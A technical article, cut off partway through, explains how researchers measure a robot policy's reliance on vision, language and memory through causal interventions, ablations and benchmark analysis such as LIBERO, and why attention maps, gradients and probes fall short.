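# Measuring how much an embodied agent relies on vision, language and memory by causal intervention

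## What an embodied agent takes in and what it means to rely on it

An embodied agent is a robot, or a simulated body in a virtual room, that turns what it senses and what a user asks for into movement. Most now receive camera images, an instruction in ordinary language, readings from their own joints and sometimes a record of the past. Researchers want to know which of these inputs an agent's decisions depend on, because an agent that succeeds for the wrong reason will fail once that reason no longer holds. They test this by causal intervention, which means changing one input, leaving the others alone and observing the effect on the action or the outcome of the task.

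A robot arm is mounted over a table with a red block and a blue block. Whenever a user types "pick up the red block", the arm does so. The network may be matching the word "red" to the red block in the image. But if every training example with this arrangement of the table ended with the red block in the gripper, the network could be responding to the arrangement alone, and the arm would make the same movement under any instruction. A recording of the successes is consistent with both explanations. One way to tell them apart is to ask for the blue block on the same table and see whether the arm still picks up the red one.

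A shortcut is a cue, such as the table layout here, that predicts the right action in the training data and that the agent uses in place of the intended input. Failures can be as ambiguous as successes. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), a study of six robot models, describes a test in which the experimenter swaps the positions of the requested object and another object but leaves the instruction unchanged. If the arm goes to the requested object's old position, either the familiar scene or the instruction may have triggered the movement, because training paired both with that position.

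### From observation to action and back

An agent's policy is the trained model that maps its inputs to its next actions. Each type of input is a modality. A robot arm usually gets its images from one camera that looks at the table from outside and another on the wrist. The instruction is a sentence that normally stays the same for the whole run. Proprioception is the robot's reading of its own state, such as the position of the arm and the opening of the gripper. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, note that almost all recent models take this reading as input, and almost always for the current moment only. Some designers write the numbers into the text prompt, while others feed them straight to the part of the network that generates actions.

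Memory is the least standard of the four inputs. A camera image shows only the current scene, and different histories can lead to the same scene. Some policies therefore receive a few earlier frames, and others read from a memory bank, a store of past observations or records. *MemoryVLA* (2025) includes real-robot tasks, such as cleaning a table while counting, in which the correct next action is ambiguous without access to earlier steps.

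Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, write the cycle down compactly. At each query q the policy π receives an observation o, made up of all the modalities, and returns an action chunk, a short sequence of K actions:

π(o_q) = (a₀, a₁, …, a_{K−1})

The robot executes these actions one after another. Each action a_t moves the world from state x_t to state x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, ε_t), where ε_t stands for chance. After the last action, the cameras and joint sensors measure the new state, and the robot queries the policy again. In Kim and Park's experiments K is 8, so the robot makes eight small movements between queries.

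An embodied agent works in a closed loop, where each action changes the world and so the later inputs. A robot that drifts slightly to the left at the start will, a few queries later, receive images it would never have received on the straight path. By contrast, an image classifier's answer about one photograph does not alter the next photograph. The loop makes it harder to change one input while holding the rest fixed.

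Most of the recent evidence concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies that turn images and an instruction into actions. They are usually built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network that has already learned from large collections of images and text. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares two VLAs with different designs. OpenVLA places the pieces of the image before a text prompt that asks what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction, then generates the action piece by piece, as a language model generates words. π0.5 has a separate "action expert" beside the vision-language model, which produces the movement by flow matching, starting from random numbers and refining them into an action. OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA that appears in many intervention studies, outputs action chunks, which are short sequences of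 actions.

Developers commonly train such policies by imitation. People steer the robot through a task, and training adjusts the network until its output matches the recorded actions. This objective doesn't specify which input the network should use. If the table layout and the instruction both predict the demonstrated movement, a policy can reach a low training error with either.

The same concern arose earlier in vision-and-language navigation, where an agent follows written directions through a building. In Room-to-Room, a benchmark from 2018, the agent receives a route in English and moves through a discretized map of a real home, with photographs as its view. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, summarize one step as

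a_t ← M(V_t, L, a_{t−1}; W)

Here M is the model, V_t the current view, L the language input and a_{t−1} the previous action. W lists the currently possible actions, which exclude moving forward when the agent faces a wall. The agent can move forward, turn, tilt its view or end the run, and it succeeds if it stops near enough to the destination. These actions are much coarser than a robot arm's, but success is ambiguous in the same way. An agent that reaches the kitchen may have followed the directions, or it may have learned patterns in typical routes, for instance that a left turn seldom follows a right turn.

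### Reliance as a causal quantity

From here on, reliance on an input means how much the policy's actions or success change when we change that input and hold the others fixed. Maps of a network's attention cannot establish reliance because they don't show what would happen if the input changed.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes causal claims from claims about correlation. E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y over the cases in which X happened to equal x. E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y when an experimenter sets X to x, whatever value X would otherwise have had. Let X be the instruction, and let Y be 1 when the robot lifts the red block and 0 when it does not. In ordinary runs, the red-block instruction may always come with the red-block layout, in which case the first average mixes the effect of the instruction with the effect of the layout. The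 second average avoids this because the experimenter sets the instruction without changing the layout.

Setting an input in this way is an intervention. For an input m, with Y now standing for success at the task, the basic effect is a difference between two success rates:

effect of m = E[Y | do(Xₘ = true input)] − E[Y | do(Xₘ = rₘ)]

The policy receives the actual input from the sensors or the user in the first term and a replacement, rₘ, in the second. For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 48 of 50 runs with the true instruction and in 12 of 50 with an empty one, from the same starting positions. The effect of the instruction is then 0.96 − 0.24 = 0.72.

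Kim and Park start each altered run from the same initial state as the unaltered one, but they do not replay the old recordings. At every query they take fresh readings from the world, replace the input under test and pass the others on unchanged. Because the robot's actions affect its later inputs, the other inputs are "held fixed" only in the sense that they keep the same source. Their values change as soon as the robot moves differently. The measured effect therefore includes all the later consequences of the intervention, including any recovery the policy makes with its remaining inputs.

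The result also depends on the choice of replacement input, rₘ. *DeRail* (2026), a study of robots whose instructions change mid-task, replaces the camera images with one constant average image, the instruction with "remain still" and proprioception with the robot's initial state. Kim and Park also use an average image, but they use an empty string for the instruction and an average state for proprioception. A policy can react differently to the two instruction replacements, because an empty string removes the request while "remain still" substitutes a different one. Kim and Park also warn that the size of an effect may partly reflect distribution shift, where the policy receives an input unlike anything in its training. A small effect can be misleading too, since another input may carry the same information as the replaced one.

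For these reasons, no single number gives a model's reliance on vision. The measured reliance depends on the policy, the tasks and what replaces the images, and it can change within a run. *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models* (2026) takes this last point furthest by estimating how much the images affect the current action while the robot works, rather than treating the importance of vision as a fixed property of the model.

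### The action, the outcome and the content

Besides measuring success after an intervention, an experimenter can query the policy twice at a single moment, changing one input, and compare the two answers. If V is the image and I and I′ are two instructions, comparing π(V, I) with π(V, I′) shows whether the instruction changes the action. *LA4VLA* (2026) tests vision this way. It keeps the instruction fixed while it removes the image, mismatches it or puts it in conflict with the words, and then examines the predicted movement. The instructions are short commands, such as moving an object horizontally to the left, so the correct direction is easy to check.

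An input's effect on the agent's immediate action is separate from its effect on success, which can only be measured over complete runs. An arm can approach the red block along a different curve and still lift it, while a shift of only a centimetre at the moment of grasping may cause the task to fail. Kim and Park therefore measure the immediate change in action and the loss of success separately.

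A large drop in success when an input is removed does not show that the policy uses the input's content to choose the right action. A policy might fail on an empty instruction because it never received one in training, yet succeed with any familiar sentence, even one that describes a different task. It would then depend on having an instruction without following it. To test for this, an experimenter can supply different but valid content and see whether the behaviour changes to match. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) hold the starting state fixed, give the policy the instruction for another task that is possible in the same scene, and check the goal conditions of every task to see which one the robot completed. This is more informative than recording only that the robot failed the new task, because a robot that carries out the old task and one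 that moves aimlessly would both fail it.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) adds a finer measure, the "grounding rate", which is how often the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not the robot finishes the task. It distinguishes a policy that chose the right object but dropped it from one that never approached it.

Content tests can also resolve the ambiguous failure described earlier. After the object swap, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* runs a test that keeps the scene unchanged but requests a different object in it. A policy driven by the scene should go to the location used in the scene's original task. A policy that has memorized a location for each instruction should go to where the newly requested object was during training. Only a policy that finds the object in the image should reach the object itself. Because these destinations differ, the arm's movement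 can be used to distinguish explanations that the swap alone could not.

### The LIBERO tasks

All of these tests need tasks in which one input could, in principle, change without the others. Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and supplied 50 human demonstrations per task. Each task has a written instruction, a starting arrangement and a goal made of simple conditions such as On(A, B) or Open(X). The simulator counts the task as done when all the conditions are true, so Y in the formula above is exactly defined.

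The benchmark has 130 tasks, in three suites of ten and a mixed collection of 100. Liu and colleagues split the collection into 90 short tasks and ten long ones. *DIVA* (2026) describes the usual VLA evaluation as covering 40 tasks: the three small suites and the ten long tasks. The long tasks make up LIBERO-Long, which the software also registers as libero_10, according to *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026).

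| Suite | The same in all ten tasks | What varies | What the starting scene reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The objects, and the goal of putting a bowl on a plate | The arrangement, and with it which of two identical bowls is the target | The task, since each has its own arrangement |
| Object | The action: put one item in a basket | The item and the objects around it | The task, since each has its own scene |
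| Goal | The objects and their arrangement | The goal | Nothing about which of the ten tasks to do |
| Long | No single scene or goal | Scenes, objects and sequences of steps | Usually the task |

LIBERO-Goal is the most important suite for tests of language. Liu and colleagues state that its tasks share the same objects with fixed spatial relationships and differ only in the goal. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) lists the instructions, which include "turn on the stove", "put the bowl on the plate" and "open the middle drawer of the cabinet". *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) confirms from the task files that the tasks share one scene and one set of objects, and that every goal can be achieved in that scene. Because the image at the first query cannot identify the task, a policy that reliably does what the user asked must be using the instruction.

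This guarantee weakens once the arm moves. *DeRail* points out that in the demonstrations, a gripper already close to an object usually goes on to grasp it. An image from the middle of a run can therefore predict the next movement quite well, even in LIBERO-Goal.

Two descriptions of LIBERO-Object seem to conflict. The overview figure by Liu and colleagues labels the suite "Different objects, same layout", whereas *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* counts ten scenes with one task each. They can both be true if "layout" means the general arrangement and "scene" includes the particular objects in it. The second description is more useful for a test of reliance because, as Xie and Alanwar also point out, each target comes with its own distractors, so a policy could recognize the surrounding objects and fetch the usual item without using the instruction. They regard the instruction as redundant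 in LIBERO-Spatial too, because the arrangement already identifies the task.

LIBERO-Long looks more demanding, and most of its goals combine two conditions, but its ten tasks are spread over nine scenes, eight of which have only one task. A policy needs the instruction to tell which task to do only in the remaining scene, a living room where the two tasks involve putting different pairs of objects in the basket. A high score on LIBERO-Long is therefore good evidence that a policy can carry out several steps in order, but weak evidence that it follows language.

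## Why attention maps, gradients and probes do not show reliance

Suppose the arm from the earlier example has a red and a blue block on its table and learns from 100 demonstrations. In 50 of them, a bowl stands beside the blocks and the instruction is to pick up the red one. In the other 50, a cup stands beside the blocks and the instruction is to pick up the blue one. A policy that uses only the instruction would pick up the right block in all 100 situations, and so would a policy that uses only the presence of the bowl or cup.

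Let I be the requested colour, S the scene and A the colour of the block that the arm picks up. For both policies, A correlates perfectly with both I and S, and P(A = blue | I = blue) = 1. An experimenter who asks for the blue block while the bowl stays on the table measures a different probability, P(A = blue | do(I = blue), S = bowl). More episodes of the same kind would not reveal it, because no demonstration combined the bowl with a request for blue.

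| Measurement | Policy that follows the instruction | Policy that follows the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the 100 ordinary episodes | 100% | 100% |
| Correlation of the action with the instruction | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation of the action with the scene | 1 | 1 |
| Picks the requested block after an instruction swap in a fixed scene | 100% | 0% |

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of swap in LIBERO-Object with two VLAs and two world-action models, which are robot policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change. With the original instructions, the four policies succeeded in 98.2% to 100% of runs. When the instruction named a different visible object, they still headed for the original one in 86.5% to 98.3% of runs and for the requested one in at most 13.0%. On physical robots, the two VLAs also picked up the original object in most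 trials, π0.5 in 74.2% and GR00T N1.7 in 90.8%.

Researchers often look inside the network instead of running such an experiment. They examine its attention weights, its gradients or the information they can decode from its activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. In the red-blue example, each of these can be the same for both policies.

### Attention weights

Most current policies are transformers, which divide their input into tokens, such as patches of an image or pieces of a word. An attention layer gives each token k a weight αₖ and passes on a weighted average of the vectors vₖ that it computes from the tokens:

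output = Σₖ αₖvₖ, with Σₖ αₖ = 1

An attention map displays these weights, often as a heat map over the camera image. It shows how much of each token's vector enters the average, but later layers may discard what a token contributed. The policy that follows the scene could therefore put half its attention weight on the word "blue" and still reach for the red block.

In the best-known critique, *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text networks that classify documents, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the attention on each word with the gradient of the output and with the change in output after they deleted the word. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37 with the gradient and 0.30 with deletion, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

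Jain and Wallace also altered the attention weights directly, leaving the word vectors and the rest of the network unchanged. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste", but they found a very different set that emphasized "was" and gave essentially the same prediction. But shuffling changed the prediction considerably for patients with diabetes, because a few words in the medical record give that diagnosis away.

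Jain and Wallace suspect that attention weights correlate weakly with gradients because their main networks read the whole text before applying attention, so the vector for each word already carries information from other words. When they used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. They caution that gradients and deletion are not ground truth either.

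Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one means by explanation. They proposed four other tests and found that the alternative attention weights, even where they exist, perform poorly on a simple diagnostic. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) addressed a narrower question, arguing that anyone who wants to know which input tokens mattered most for a prediction should use a method designed to measure that. Reliance is a question of this narrower kind, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence does little to support attention as a measure of it.

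Robot policies have the same problem, since their layers also mix information from images and words. Attention maps can also fail to show a real change inside the network. *STAR* (2026) describes a method that alters a VLA's internal activations while the model runs. The attention maps from actions to image patches look much the same after the change, and the share of attention on the task's object stays close to its original value.

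*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) compares attention in π0.5 with a score based on interventions. In a jar-closing task, attention spreads over irrelevant background textures, while the interventional score concentrates on the robot arm, the gripper fingers and the lid. These heat maps come from a single task, so they don't show how often the two measures differ. Attention provides causal evidence only when an experimenter changes it, as Shi and colleagues do by blocking the path from instruction or image tokens to the action.

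### Dropping the modality with the most attention

The difference matters in practice when developers use attention to decide how to train a robot. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, wanted a two-armed robot to keep working when its cameras briefly fail. Its policy receives an instruction, images from three cameras and the electric currents in its motors, which carry information about contact. They define the policy's "dependence" on modality m as its share of attention, averaged over layers and attention heads:

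pₘ = attention to the tokens of m / attention to all tokens

Each training step identifies the modality with the largest attention share, and the next step blanks out all of that modality's tokens in randomly selected examples. The probability of blanking rises to 0.6 partway through training and returns to zero before the end. The training objective also includes a term that rewards equal attention shares.

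The evaluation covered six tasks, including closing a zipper and pulling out a plug, with five trials each. With all inputs available, the ordinary policy succeeded in 14 of 30 trials and the policy trained with targeted dropout in 15. The experimenters then blanked all camera tokens with 10% probability at each query. The ordinary policy fell to 2 successes, while the targeted-dropout policy stayed at 15.

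The drop from 14 to 2 is good interventional evidence that the ordinary policy needs its images. But it doesn't confirm that the policy relies on vision most, because the experimenters never blanked the instruction or the motor currents at test time. That comparison matters because the method targeted vision in 51% of steps during the dropout phase and motor currents in 45%, and no experiment checks whether the policy relied most on motor currents in that 45%.

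The attention shares at the end of training (0.29 for language, 0.37 for vision and 0.34 for motor currents) also do not establish balanced reliance. The objective directly rewarded balanced attention, and its extra term had already produced the same shares before any dropout began. The policy may have coped with missing images simply because it was sometimes trained without them.

Shikada and colleagues also trained a policy with randomly chosen dropout, which succeeded in only 4 of 30 trials with all inputs present. They acknowledge that this comparison cannot isolate the benefit of choosing by attention, because the random version also lacked the term for equal shares. They also state that they have not shown a causal link between the corrected shares and robustness. A direct check would be to blank each of the three inputs in turn in the ordinary policy and compare the drops in success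 rate with the attention shares.

Another weakness of the formula is that it sums attention over tokens. If a policy spread its attention evenly over 90 image tokens and 10 instruction tokens, vision's share would be 0.9 even though no image token received more weight than an instruction token.

### Gradients and saliency maps

The gradient ∂f/∂x measures how fast a network's output f changes as one input value x changes slightly. Many methods multiply this gradient by the input. For a linear function f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the products are w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, which sum to the output. *MAEA* (Jain, Tamarapalli et al., 2023) uses the product because image and language features can have very different numerical scales, which makes their raw gradients hard to compare.

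Their framework, which first appeared in 2022 as *MAFEA*, estimates how much each modality contributes to an action. They applied it to four policies trained on ALFRED, a simulated benchmark in which a household robot follows instructions for tasks such as making coffee. Near the end of each network, a fusion layer combines features from the current image, the instruction and the previous action. For every feature xᵢ at this layer, they compute

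αᵢ = xᵢ · ∂(max f)/∂xᵢ

where max f is the probability of the action that the policy rates most likely. They then combine the values for each modality as √(Σᵢ αᵢ²), known as the L2 norm, and convert the results to percentages.

Attribution for the Episodic Transformer was by far highest on vision. For MOCA, it was slightly higher on language than on the other inputs. For the benchmark's baseline policy and HiTUT, the best performer of the four, it was fairly balanced, with somewhat more on vision. Jain and colleagues did not remove any inputs to test whether the policies' behaviour matched these percentages.

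A small version of the red-blue example shows how gradient measures could miss reliance on the instruction. Let l = 0 stand for a request for red and l = 1 for a request for blue. The policy's output is f = l, and the arm takes the blue block when f is above 0.5, so the instruction fully determines the choice. Yet for a red request the gradient is 1 and the input is 0, so gradient times input assigns the instruction no contribution. If f instead stays flat near l = 0 and l = 1 and jumps in between, the gradient alone is close to zero for both requests, although swapping them still reverses the action. Both measures also describe only the next action, not success at the task.

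For ALFRED, Jain and colleagues computed attributions along expert trajectories because the policies' own runs often got stuck, for instance facing a wall. The percentages therefore describe the policies in situations they may seldom reach by themselves. The same calculation also gave a balanced result for untrained HiTUT networks, so HiTUT's balance after training is weak evidence about what it learned.

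Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter to a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested them by comparing trained image classifiers with copies whose weights were replaced by random values, starting at the output layer and working down. If a map depends on what the network learned, it should change. Plain gradient maps did, but maps from a popular variant called Guided Backpropagation did not. Retraining networks on shuffled labels also changed the plain gradient maps substantially.

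In gradient-times-input maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible even after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because multiplying by the input copies some of the picture into the map. But the pattern of positive and negative values stopped resembling the original map's almost immediately. MAEA's L2 norm discards these signs, although it works on internal features rather than pixels, so the finding may not transfer directly.

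*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later weakened the case for this test by finding that its result depends on the data. It found that Guided Backpropagation passes when the images contain several objects and the task determines which one matters. Even without this problem, passing would show only that a map responds to training, not that the highlighted inputs drive the output.

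In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims from 11 papers that had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents, and found further experimental evidence for only three. They then tested some typical explanations by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, a bright spot on a gap in the wall suggests that the agent aims for such tunnels. They moved the wall sideways with its tunnel intact, and the bright spot weakened when the wall moved one way and strengthened when it moved the other, so a tunnel alone could not explain it.

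In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, saliency maps highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, randomized it or made it count down. These changes harmed the agent's performance to different degrees, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The score did affect the agent, but the maps did not show which changes to it would harm performance.

### Probes and unused information

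A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a trained network, without changing the network. If the probe can predict the requested object, the activations contain information about the request, but the policy may not use it. In the red-blue example, the policy that follows the scene could preserve the word "blue" perfectly through many layers without it ever affecting the arm's movements.

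Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can detect information a network does not need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only examples whose main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe on one of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A probe on a network of the same design trained on mixed tenses reached 82.9%.

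Much of this information came from word representations the networks inherited from earlier training. VLAs inherit far more from their pretrained vision-language models, so a probe that finds the instruction may be detecting information the model already encoded before it was trained to control a robot. Even in networks without inherited representations, probes detected tense with above-chance accuracy. In an artificial task about the first letters of two strings, Ravichander and colleagues inserted an irrelevant letter at random, and a probe could detect that too.

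In the LIBERO-Object swaps, Jiang and colleagues trained probes on activations from ten scenes, each paired with six possible targets. The probes recovered the newly requested object with high accuracy, but the robot policies mostly reached for the old one. Attention from the words for the new target could also remain on the original object. These attention maps matched the behaviour, but it took the swap to show what the policies would do.

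Probe accuracy can still be related to performance. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) tested world-action models on 515 instructions across 256 scenes and found that instructions whose targets were easier to decode tended to have higher success rates. The paper notes that this association does not establish causality, and treats it as a reason to test whether training for better decodability improves instruction following. Even if it did, there would be some doubt about why, since the extra training could also change other parts of the network.

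*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) pairs its probes with a causal check. Once a probe has found a direction u, of length 1, along which the activation h carries information, the experimenter can remove that component:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

If the action changes when the network continues from h′, the component affected it. Otherwise, the component was not necessary for the action in that situation, however accurate the probe was. The same information may have been available elsewhere.

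### Choosing what to intervene on

These indirect methods take much less computation than closed-loop experiments, which require a complete run for every altered input and starting position. An ordinary run already produces the attention weights. A gradient requires one backward pass through the network, and researchers can train many probes on one set of saved activations.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) searched for the layers through which the instruction affects a VLA's actions. They selected layers with a gradient estimate, attribution patching, and then checked them with the exact test, activation patching. Activation patching runs the model on a corrupted instruction but inserts the activation from the correct instruction at one layer. It needs a new pass for each layer and position, while attribution patching estimates the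 effects for all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

The estimate closely matched the exact effects in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, so its accuracy on one robot model does not guarantee accuracy on another. Checking only the layers the estimate selects would miss any important layer it wrongly ranks low, so the check should also include some low-ranked layers.

Atrey and colleagues likewise recommend saliency maps as exploratory tools. They ask researchers to turn a map into a claim that names the highlighted object, what the agent has supposedly learned about it and the behaviour that should follow. Ordinary data can sometimes weaken such a claim before any intervention. In Amidar, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, but distance and saliency had no consistent relation across 1,000 frames, and an intervention that moved the enemies confirmed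 this.

A failed probe can also save effort. Ravichander and colleagues consider a negative result potentially more informative than a positive one, because a network cannot use information that its activations lack. However, a simple probe may miss information encoded in a complicated form. In the ALFRED attributions, MOCA's attribution moved steadily from the earlier to the later words of the instruction as the task progressed. Changing the last step of the instruction would test whether the policy really uses the words in that order. If it does, the change should affect its actions late in the run and leave the early ones mostly intact.

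## Training a policy without one of its inputs

Suppose an experimenter deletes the instruction from all 100 red-and-blue-block demonstrations and trains a new policy on what remains. The new policy can still succeed in every ordinary episode by using the bowl or cup as a cue.

This procedure is a retrained ablation. The experimenter chooses an input m and a fixed replacement for it, such as a vector of zeros or an empty string. They put the replacement into every training example, train a fresh network with the same architecture and the same recipe, and keep the replacement in place during testing. Finally, they compare the new policy with one that had all its inputs throughout. If S(θ, x) is the success rate of a network with weights θ that receives inputs x, the comparison is

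D_retrained = S(θ_full, all inputs) − S(θ₋ₘ, m replaced)

Test-time replacement, which gives the effect defined earlier, keeps the weights of the full policy:

D_replaced = S(θ_full, all inputs) − S(θ_full, m replaced)

Only D_replaced measures how much a given policy relies on an input. D_retrained compares two different policies and estimates how well a network of this kind can solve the task without that input. In the block example, D_retrained is zero for the instruction whether the full policy learned to follow the instruction or the scene.

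Sometimes we can calculate the highest score that any policy could reach without a given input. If the full policy scores well above that limit, it must be using the input. The score of one network retrained without the input is weaker evidence, because a better network might have scored higher with the same remaining inputs.

### Navigation agents without vision or language

Thomason and colleagues applied this test to navigation and question answering in simulated buildings. They kept each model's published architecture and training code and replaced the visual features, the language or both with zero vectors. With both set to zero, the navigation agent still received its previous action and the list of available moves.

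In Room-to-Room buildings not used in training, the agent with language but no vision reached its destination in 22.1% of runs, compared with 19.6% for the full agent. The agent with vision but no language succeeded in 16.6% of runs, and the agent with neither in 17.1%. The benchmark's own baseline, which set off in a random direction and took up to five steps forward, succeeded in 16.3%. The full agent's three-point lead over this baseline therefore did not show that it could use its images, since the agent without vision did better.

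However, the ranking depended on the training method. The figures above come from teacher forcing, in which the agent always takes the correct action during training, whatever it predicted, so it never leaves the correct route. Thomason and colleagues also used student forcing, in which the agent acts on its own predictions and learns which action would put it on the shortest path to the goal. With student forcing, the full agent reached 21.8% in new buildings, against 13.9% with language alone and 13.3% with vision alone. The task and architecture were the same, so the language-only agent did well under teacher forcing partly because of the training method.

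The results also depended on the dataset. In Embodied Question Answering, an agent answers questions about objects in a house. A model without images answered 48.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 64.0% for the full model and 19.8% for always giving the most common answer. Some answers could be guessed from the question alone. For example, half of the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" were grey. IQUAD V1, another question-answering benchmark, used randomly generated arrangements to prevent such guesses. Its full model answered 88.3% of questions about new rooms correctly, while the models with one input scored within two points of the 41.7% expected from always giving the most common answer.

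In *Are You Looking?*, Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019) checked whether stronger Room-to-Room agents had the same problem. They set all visual features to zero in two leading models, Speaker-Follower and Self-Monitoring, during both training and testing. The agents without vision still received the instruction and the structure of the possible routes. A run counted as a success if the agent stopped within three metres of the goal.

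| Model and training method | Known buildings, no vision | Known buildings, with vision | New buildings, no vision | New buildings, with vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower, student forcing | 29.7% | 53.3% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
| Speaker-Follower, teacher forcing | 34.1% | 40.4% | 35.2% | 29.0% |
| Self-Monitoring, student forcing | 36.1% | 62.8% | 39.7% | 40.5% |
| Self-Monitoring, teacher forcing | 34.3% | 44.0% | 32.2% | 32.8% |

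Vision helped every agent in the buildings it had trained in. In new buildings, vision made Speaker-Follower worse and improved Self-Monitoring by less than one point. This pattern would make sense if the agents had learned what particular staircases and doors looked like from the training data, which covered only 61 buildings.

Hu and colleagues attribute the success of the agents without vision to the map, which has fixed viewpoints with only a few directions to move from each. If the instruction is "turn left at the couch" and there is only one left turn on the map, the agent can follow the instruction without seeing the couch.

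Images did contain information useful in new buildings, despite the results in the table. When Hu and colleagues gave Speaker-Follower the names and positions of detected objects in addition to the original image features, its success in new buildings rose from 29.0% to 39.8%, above the 35.2% of the best agent without vision. They also averaged the predictions of two Self-Monitoring agents at each step. A pair with one visual and one non-visual agent reached 46.9%, compared with 43.5% for two visual agents and 41.0% for two non-visual ones, so the visual agent evidently got some routes right that the other got wrong. The original ablation measured the value of vision only to a network that represented it in a particular way, and that value was small.

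When Thomason and colleagues wrote, many papers tested an agent without language or without vision, but didn't run both tests. They recommended reporting both ablations with every new result, because a random baseline doesn't show how much a model can gain from regularities in a single input. Benchmark designers took up the recommendation and tested single-input agents on the household benchmark ALFRED, the navigation benchmark VLN-CE and the multilingual Room-Across-Room, all from 2020. On all three, these agents did worse than agents with both inputs. VLN-CE removed the fixed viewpoints and let the agent move freely, and Room-Across-Room used more varied routes, so an agent had less to gain from the map alone.

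### Robot arms that never receive an instruction

The surprising agent was the one without vision in the navigation studies, but for robot arms it is the one without language. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran three pilot experiments with a VLA that joins the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to a separate action generator. In each, they masked the instruction throughout training, so the policy had to choose its actions from the images.

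The first experiment used 24 simulated tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, such as putting a can into a drawer and closing it. The vision-only policy succeeded in 44.6% of runs on average, compared with 47.8% for the policy with instructions. If each task was run 50 times, each average would cover 1,200 runs, and the difference between them would have a standard error of about two points. The 3.2-point gap is therefore barely distinguishable from zero.

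The averages are similar, but the results on individual tasks differ widely. The vision-only policy succeeded more often at putting a bottle into a cabinet (70% against 46%) and less often at moving an object from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%). Withholding the instruction seems unlikely to improve performance on the bottle task, so some of this variation probably comes from chance or from differences between training runs. Lian and colleagues took the 47.8% from the published results of starVLA, the software they built on, so the two policies are less closely matched than if they had been trained side by side.

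For the second experiment, they trained one policy on all four LIBERO suites. The last row of the table below gives the best score a policy could get without the instruction, given the tasks in each suite, if it completes one goal per run and they test every task equally often.

| | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the instruction | 97.8% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 92.0% |
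| Trained without the instruction | 90.2% | 99.6% | 9.8% | 86.0% |
| Highest possible without the instruction | 100% | 100% | 10% | 90% |

The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share a starting scene, so a policy without the instruction will pick the right task one time in ten, however skilfully it moves. The vision-only policy's success rate was very close to that 10%. In LIBERO-Long, eight tasks have their own scene and the other two share one, so the policy can complete the eight and, on average, one of the other two, which limits its success rate to 90%.

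The ordinary policy's 97.4% on LIBERO-Goal therefore proves that it uses its instruction there. Its 92.0% on LIBERO-Long is only two points above the limit, and its scores on Spatial and Object are consistent with not using language. The averages over the four suites, 71.4% for the vision-only policy and 96.5% for the ordinary one, hide that almost all of the difference comes from one suite.

In the third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained on BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two collections of real-robot demonstrations, and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the training scenes. At the end of training, the error in predicted actions was 0.13 for the vision-only policy and 0.08 for the policy with instructions. Lian and colleagues call these values comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. In SimplerEnv, the vision-only policy succeeded in almost no runs, whereas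 the same model trained with instructions averaged 55.2% success over four tasks. Both policies faced the same change of appearance, so the instructions improved performance in the new environment much more than the training errors suggested. The success rate alone doesn't show whether the vision-only policy went for the wrong object or made no sensible movement at all.

Lian and colleagues argue from these pilots that standard VLAs often ignore language. The results show only that the data would allow them to. A network that receives both inputs could still learn to use the instruction, even where the image would have been enough. Showing that trained policies do neglect the instruction requires tests on those policies, such as the swaps in which Jiang and colleagues saw robots head for the original object.

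### How much information the instruction can add

The difference between LIBERO-Goal and the other suites has a simple expression in information theory. If a variable L takes each value l with probability p(l), its entropy measures our uncertainty about it in bits:

H(L) = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

Let L be the instruction, V the image and A the action in the demonstrations. H(L | V) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once we know the image. H(L | A, V) is what remains once we know the action too. The difference is the conditional mutual information between instruction and action:

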